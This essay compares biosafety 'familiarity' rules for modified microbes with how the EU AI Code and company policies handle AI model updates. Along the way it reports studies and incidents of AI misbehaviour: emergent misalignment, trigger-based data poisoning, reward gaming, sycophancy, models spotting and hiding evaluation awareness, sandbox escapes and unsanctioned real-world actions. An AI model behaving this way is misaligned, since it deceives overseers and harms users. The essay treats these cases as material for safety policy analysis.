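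The two schemes also differ in who decides what counts as safe. GILSP hosts must meet common criteria, such as not causing disease. Under the Code, each developer writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could assess equally dangerous models and only one of the models would qualify as a reference.

### Changes that call for a new assessment

Under the Code, a developer must repeat the full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for a model's safety has been materially undermined. Such grounds can include material changes in the model's capabilities or behaviour, whether from further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. They can also include a new use for the model, a serious incident, or a better test that casts doubt on earlier results, so a developer may have to reassess a model it hasn't altered.

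Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, in force since July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months, rather than with each release. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. If a model in internal use significantly increases certain risks, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis.

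A public model with unchanged abilities but worse behaviour might not be covered until the next Risk Report. Under the Code, however, a material change in behaviour can be enough to require a new assessment before release. Anthropic signed the Code, so it has to follow both sets of rules.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument similar to the familiarity principle. It cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as evidence that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, is unlikely in the newer ones. The company also supports this conclusion with evidence about how it trained the new models and a direct assessment of their behaviour. It lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which would make experience with smaller models a poor guide.

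Earlier company frameworks relied more on fixed thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, required certain safeguards at set levels of capability, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Under its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A schedule like this can catch a series of small updates that no single comparison would flag. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 instead covered incremental updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability, as well as major changes to how people could use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it.

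California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law does not define a substantial modification, but the biggest developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

Some companies also compare their models with a competitor's. A developer might argue that its model adds little danger because rivals have already released an equally risky one. The 1989 experts required evidence that the existing product was safe as well as similar, and this argument shows only similarity. CADE reports that the AI Office told signatories to reserve the clauses that allow this reasoning for exceptional circumstances and to apply appropriate safeguards. Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust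 must approve any Risk Report in which this reasoning plays a major part.

### Developers as judges of similarity

In both the EU and California, the developer first judges whether a model has changed enough to matter. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance, and that providers need not disclose choices such as when to stop testing. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups also object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as evaluation results.

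GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk, which makes their results hard to compare and such checks harder to carry out. It also warns that evaluations have less consistently covered special access programmes for trusted users, which may materially change a model's risk. A comparison between two standard public versions could miss any such difference.

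The Code includes some protection against self-serving judgements inside a company. Developers can satisfy its rule on responsibilities partly by assigning an executive to monitor risk management who is not also responsible for research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this rule as the part of its parent commitment that most needs clarification.

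Japan also lets firms judge similarity, now that METI officials no longer confirm each GILSP organism. But METI made that change only after its officials had checked such judgements for years. The EU let AI developers judge similarity from the start, before it had any record of how well they did so.

The AI Office can now begin to build one. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August.

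## Where the comparison between organisms and AI models holds and fails

The case for asking less of a modified microbe and the case for asking less of an updated AI model rest on much the same argument. Neither the OECD nor the European Commission sets it out in this form, but it has five premises:

1. Assessors understand the predecessor well.
2. They know what has changed, and the change is limited.
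3. A limited change has limited effects, or tests reveal the rest.
4. People will use the new version in the same setting as the old one.
5. If the assessors turn out to be wrong, someone can contain the error.

Strength in one premise can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a mistake about the effects of a change matters less if a company can reverse the change the same day.

### The predecessor's record

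Researchers isolated *E. coli* K-12 in 1922 and had worked with it for more than sixty years when the Blue Book appeared. Bakers and brewers have used yeast for thousands of years. Most AI models have been in use for only months. In the year after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On average, each version was in use for only two or three months before the next one replaced it.

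Experience can be measured by the number of users as well as by time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and a version with even a fraction of those users will quickly show its common and obvious faults. Heavy use is much less likely to expose a rare form of misuse, or a harm that takes a year to appear.

Biologists can also often explain why a host is safe, for instance because it can't make a nutrient it needs. AI developers have every weight of their own models, but they generally can't tell from the weights why a model refuses a dangerous request or whether it will keep refusing. The Code presumes that developers know their own models well enough, which is reasonable if knowing means having access to information but much more doubtful if it means understanding.

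### How large a change is

Developers can describe a model update more exactly than biologists could usually describe a modified organism in 1986. They can list every training example and subtract the old weights from the new ones. Under GILSP, however, an assessor needs to know the function of the inserted DNA as well as its sequence. An assessor can say that a gene codes for growth hormone, but nobody can yet say what millions of small weight changes do.

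Version numbers are not a reliable measure of how much a model's abilities have changed. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026 and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this judgment mainly on the model's results on one research task and information from Anthropic. Anyone who assumed that 5.2 was a minor revision of 5.1 would have underestimated the change in ability.

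### Small changes with large effects

The Blue Book warned that a small genetic change can have a significant effect, but its experts could also cite experiments that had looked for unexpected hazards from inserted DNA and found none. Researchers running comparable experiments on fine-tuning have found unexpected effects.

The best-known study is by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the assistant did not disclose. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". The effect disappeared in a control experiment where the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.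 Both sets of examples contained the same kind of code, so an assessor who looked only at the code could not have told which set would cause misalignment.

Later work has made emergent misalignment somewhat more predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, confirmed that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict a fine-tuned model's scores on particular questions from the internal activity those questions produced in the model before fine-tuning. Knowing the earlier model therefore helps, as the familiarity argument assumes. But predicting which questions a model will answer worst after a known kind of bad training is easier than recognising in advance that ordinary-looking data is bad.

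Harmful data can also look harmless in a test. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned small models on "poisoned" examples, chosen to induce a trait, and then diluted these with clean ones. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect.

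The test of misalignment used 970 examples. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming a task's marking criteria after being told that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own answers under a normal instruction. After training on poisoned examples alone, the model gave misaligned responses 6.7 per cent of the time under the unusual instruction, about the same as an untrained model. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. The rate under the normal instruction did not change.

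The explanation Clarke and colleagues suggest is that if every training example contains both the task and the trigger (the name Michael, or the unusual instruction), the model has no basis for linking the trait to the trigger in particular. Clean examples of the same task provide the contrast it needs. In the German experiment, the poison needed a trigger to work, and it had no effect when there were too few poisoned examples, however much clean data the researchers added.

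This complicates any review that approves the parts of an update separately. A developer could test two datasets separately, find no effect from either, and still create a hidden fault by combining them. Ordinary tests might also miss the fault, because it appears only with the trigger. For a similar reason, GILSP assessors check the finished organism as well as its parts.

These experiments used deliberately chosen data, and Clarke and colleagues worked with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The experiments show that small updates can have broad effects, but not how often normal updates do. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, however, was a normal commercial update.

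OpenAI had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

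OpenAI's review before release included automated tests, trials with a small number of users, and expert testers. The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some experts said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

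### What tests can reveal

AI developers have some advantages over plant breeders. They can test the exact weights they will release, while a breeder tests some plants and sells the seed of others. They can also put thousands of questions to the old and new versions side by side, and repeat the test the next day if a result looks odd. A field trial takes a season and can't be repeated in the same weather. Automated tests are so cheap to repeat that saving money is a poor reason to skip them, though it is a better reason to limit the use of outside experts' time.

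Testing a new version can also show that it is safer than the last. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Nobody could have inferred that improvement from the older model's record. A rule that assumed each version to be about as dangerous as the last would have overestimated the danger in this case.

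The difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported from its pre-release testing that several properties people rely on to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

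A model may suspect it is being tested and then behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic therefore used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases where the awareness affected behaviour. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes these figures from the company's documentation and objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

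Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness that it was being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. If that holds generally, tests make models look safer than they are.

Comparing two versions on the same test would cancel this error only if both recognised the test equally often. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. A new version that is better at spotting tests may therefore appear as safe as the old one, or safer, without any real improvement.

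How much this matters for Anthropic's recent models is in dispute. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in one set of tests but disagree about whether training or test awareness was the reason. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent in the sandbox tests is too large for me to dismiss as an artefact, but it does not by itself settle the question.

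Bacteria also behave differently in a flask and in a river, and biologists allow for that when they design a trial. But bacteria do not change their behaviour because someone is testing them, so GILSP contains no safeguard against that. The Code, by contrast, requires developers to use methods that minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, including deliberate underperformance, and this applies to the light-weight benchmarks used to claim similarity. No developer has yet shown that it can fully do this with a model that so often identifies its situation as a possible test.

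### The setting of use

The Blue Book called for a new evaluation when an identical organism moved from the laboratory to a production tank, and the bentgrass case showed how far a familiar trait can spread in an unfamiliar landscape. An AI model's setting can change just as much while its weights stay the same. A company may connect the model to new tools, let it work for longer without human approval, or offer it to many more people. The European Commission's Code lists tools, human oversight and number of users among possible sources of risk.

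Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and is open to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which lacks those safeguards. A clean record for Mythos among vetted laboratories would not show that it was safe for the public, and Fable's record among the public is little evidence of what a skilled biologist could do with Mythos.

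Users can also change the setting in which a model is used themselves. OpenAI found that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Flattery that would only irritate someone asking about cooking can seriously harm someone in distress.

A company that runs its own model has more control over the conditions in which it is used than a farmer has over the wind. The company can restrict the model's tools, limit how quickly people can send requests, and monitor for misuse. That control weakens when other firms build the model into their own software, and it largely disappears once the company publishes the weights.

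### Containing an error

OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The growers in Oregon removed their bentgrass crop within months, but researchers were still finding resistant seedlings three years later.

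The strongest point in favour of light review for AI updates is that a developer that hosts a model on its own computers can keep an exact copy of the old version and restore it. A firm can freeze a stock of microbes, but it can't recall any that have escaped.

Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a 2026 AISI cybersecurity test. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards, so the figure does not describe normal use. But the test shows that a hosted model's effects can spread beyond the computers its developer controls. A developer also can't reverse an update quickly unless it detects the fault quickly. Flattery was obvious within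 days, but a fault that appears only with a rare trigger could go unnoticed for as long as the version is in use.

Published weights are closer to an escaped organism. The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the measures for a model with unacceptable risks, but a developer can't delete copies that others have downloaded, and anyone with a copy can fine-tune it further. An organism reproduces without help, which makes it harder to contain than a model that people normally have to copy and run. However, a weakened laboratory strain may die out in a river, while a file does not lose its abilities with time. The Code suggests holding back the weights at first as one possible safeguard, which keeps withdrawal possible while the developer learns how people use the model.

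### Accumulated drift

Even if every comparison between neighbouring versions is sound, many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a rule allows each update to score at most a margin *m* above the version before it. If the original scores *s*, the first update can reach *s* + *m* and the *n*th can reach *s* + *nm*. If the rule instead compares every update with the original, none can exceed *s* + *m*.

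Take a model that solves 12 per cent of tasks on a benchmark of cyberattacks, with a margin of one percentage point:

| Update | Highest score if each update is compared with the last | Highest score if each is compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 13 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 5th | 17 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 10th | 22 per cent | 13 per cent |

This is the worst case, in which every update uses the whole margin in the same direction. If the differences were random and independent, many would cancel out, and the typical gap would grow with the square root of the number of updates. But developers try to make their models more capable, so the differences will tend to be in the same direction.

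Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation for the models, makes a similar complaint about tests for biological risk. The results were a modest improvement on earlier models, and Mowshowitz writes that "the frog continues to boil". Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that this step crossed a dangerous line, but doubts that the method would give advance warning of a step that did.

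Even a fixed reference controls only what the developer measures. OpenAI had no required test for flattery, so flattery could have increased under either rule.

The Code compares a new model with a safe reference model, which need not be its immediate predecessor. Drift can therefore build up only if an update that used the exemptions can later serve as a reference. A reference model must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" unless it was on the market before the Code appeared. A developer could argue that the exemption from outside testing is part of that process, so an update that lawfully skipped the testing has still completed the process. On that reading, each update could become the reference for the next, and the gap could grow to *nm*.

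However, other wording in the Code supports the narrower reading, that a model must complete the full process to serve as a reference. If a reference model loses its status, the developer may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process for the model that relied on it. This implies that the dependent model had not completed the whole process and so could not have been a reference. Under the Code, signatories are also to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The narrower reading seems better to me on both grounds, but the text does not state it outright.

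Under either reading, developers must still decide whether each version's risks are acceptable in their own right, with a safety margin. For the four risks that every signatory must consider, they do this by defining tiers of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. If a series of updates gradually made a model better at cyberattacks, it should eventually reach a higher tier, even if no single update looked important. Gradual changes in behaviour are easier to miss, because the Code allows but does not require developers to include a model's tendencies in the tiers.
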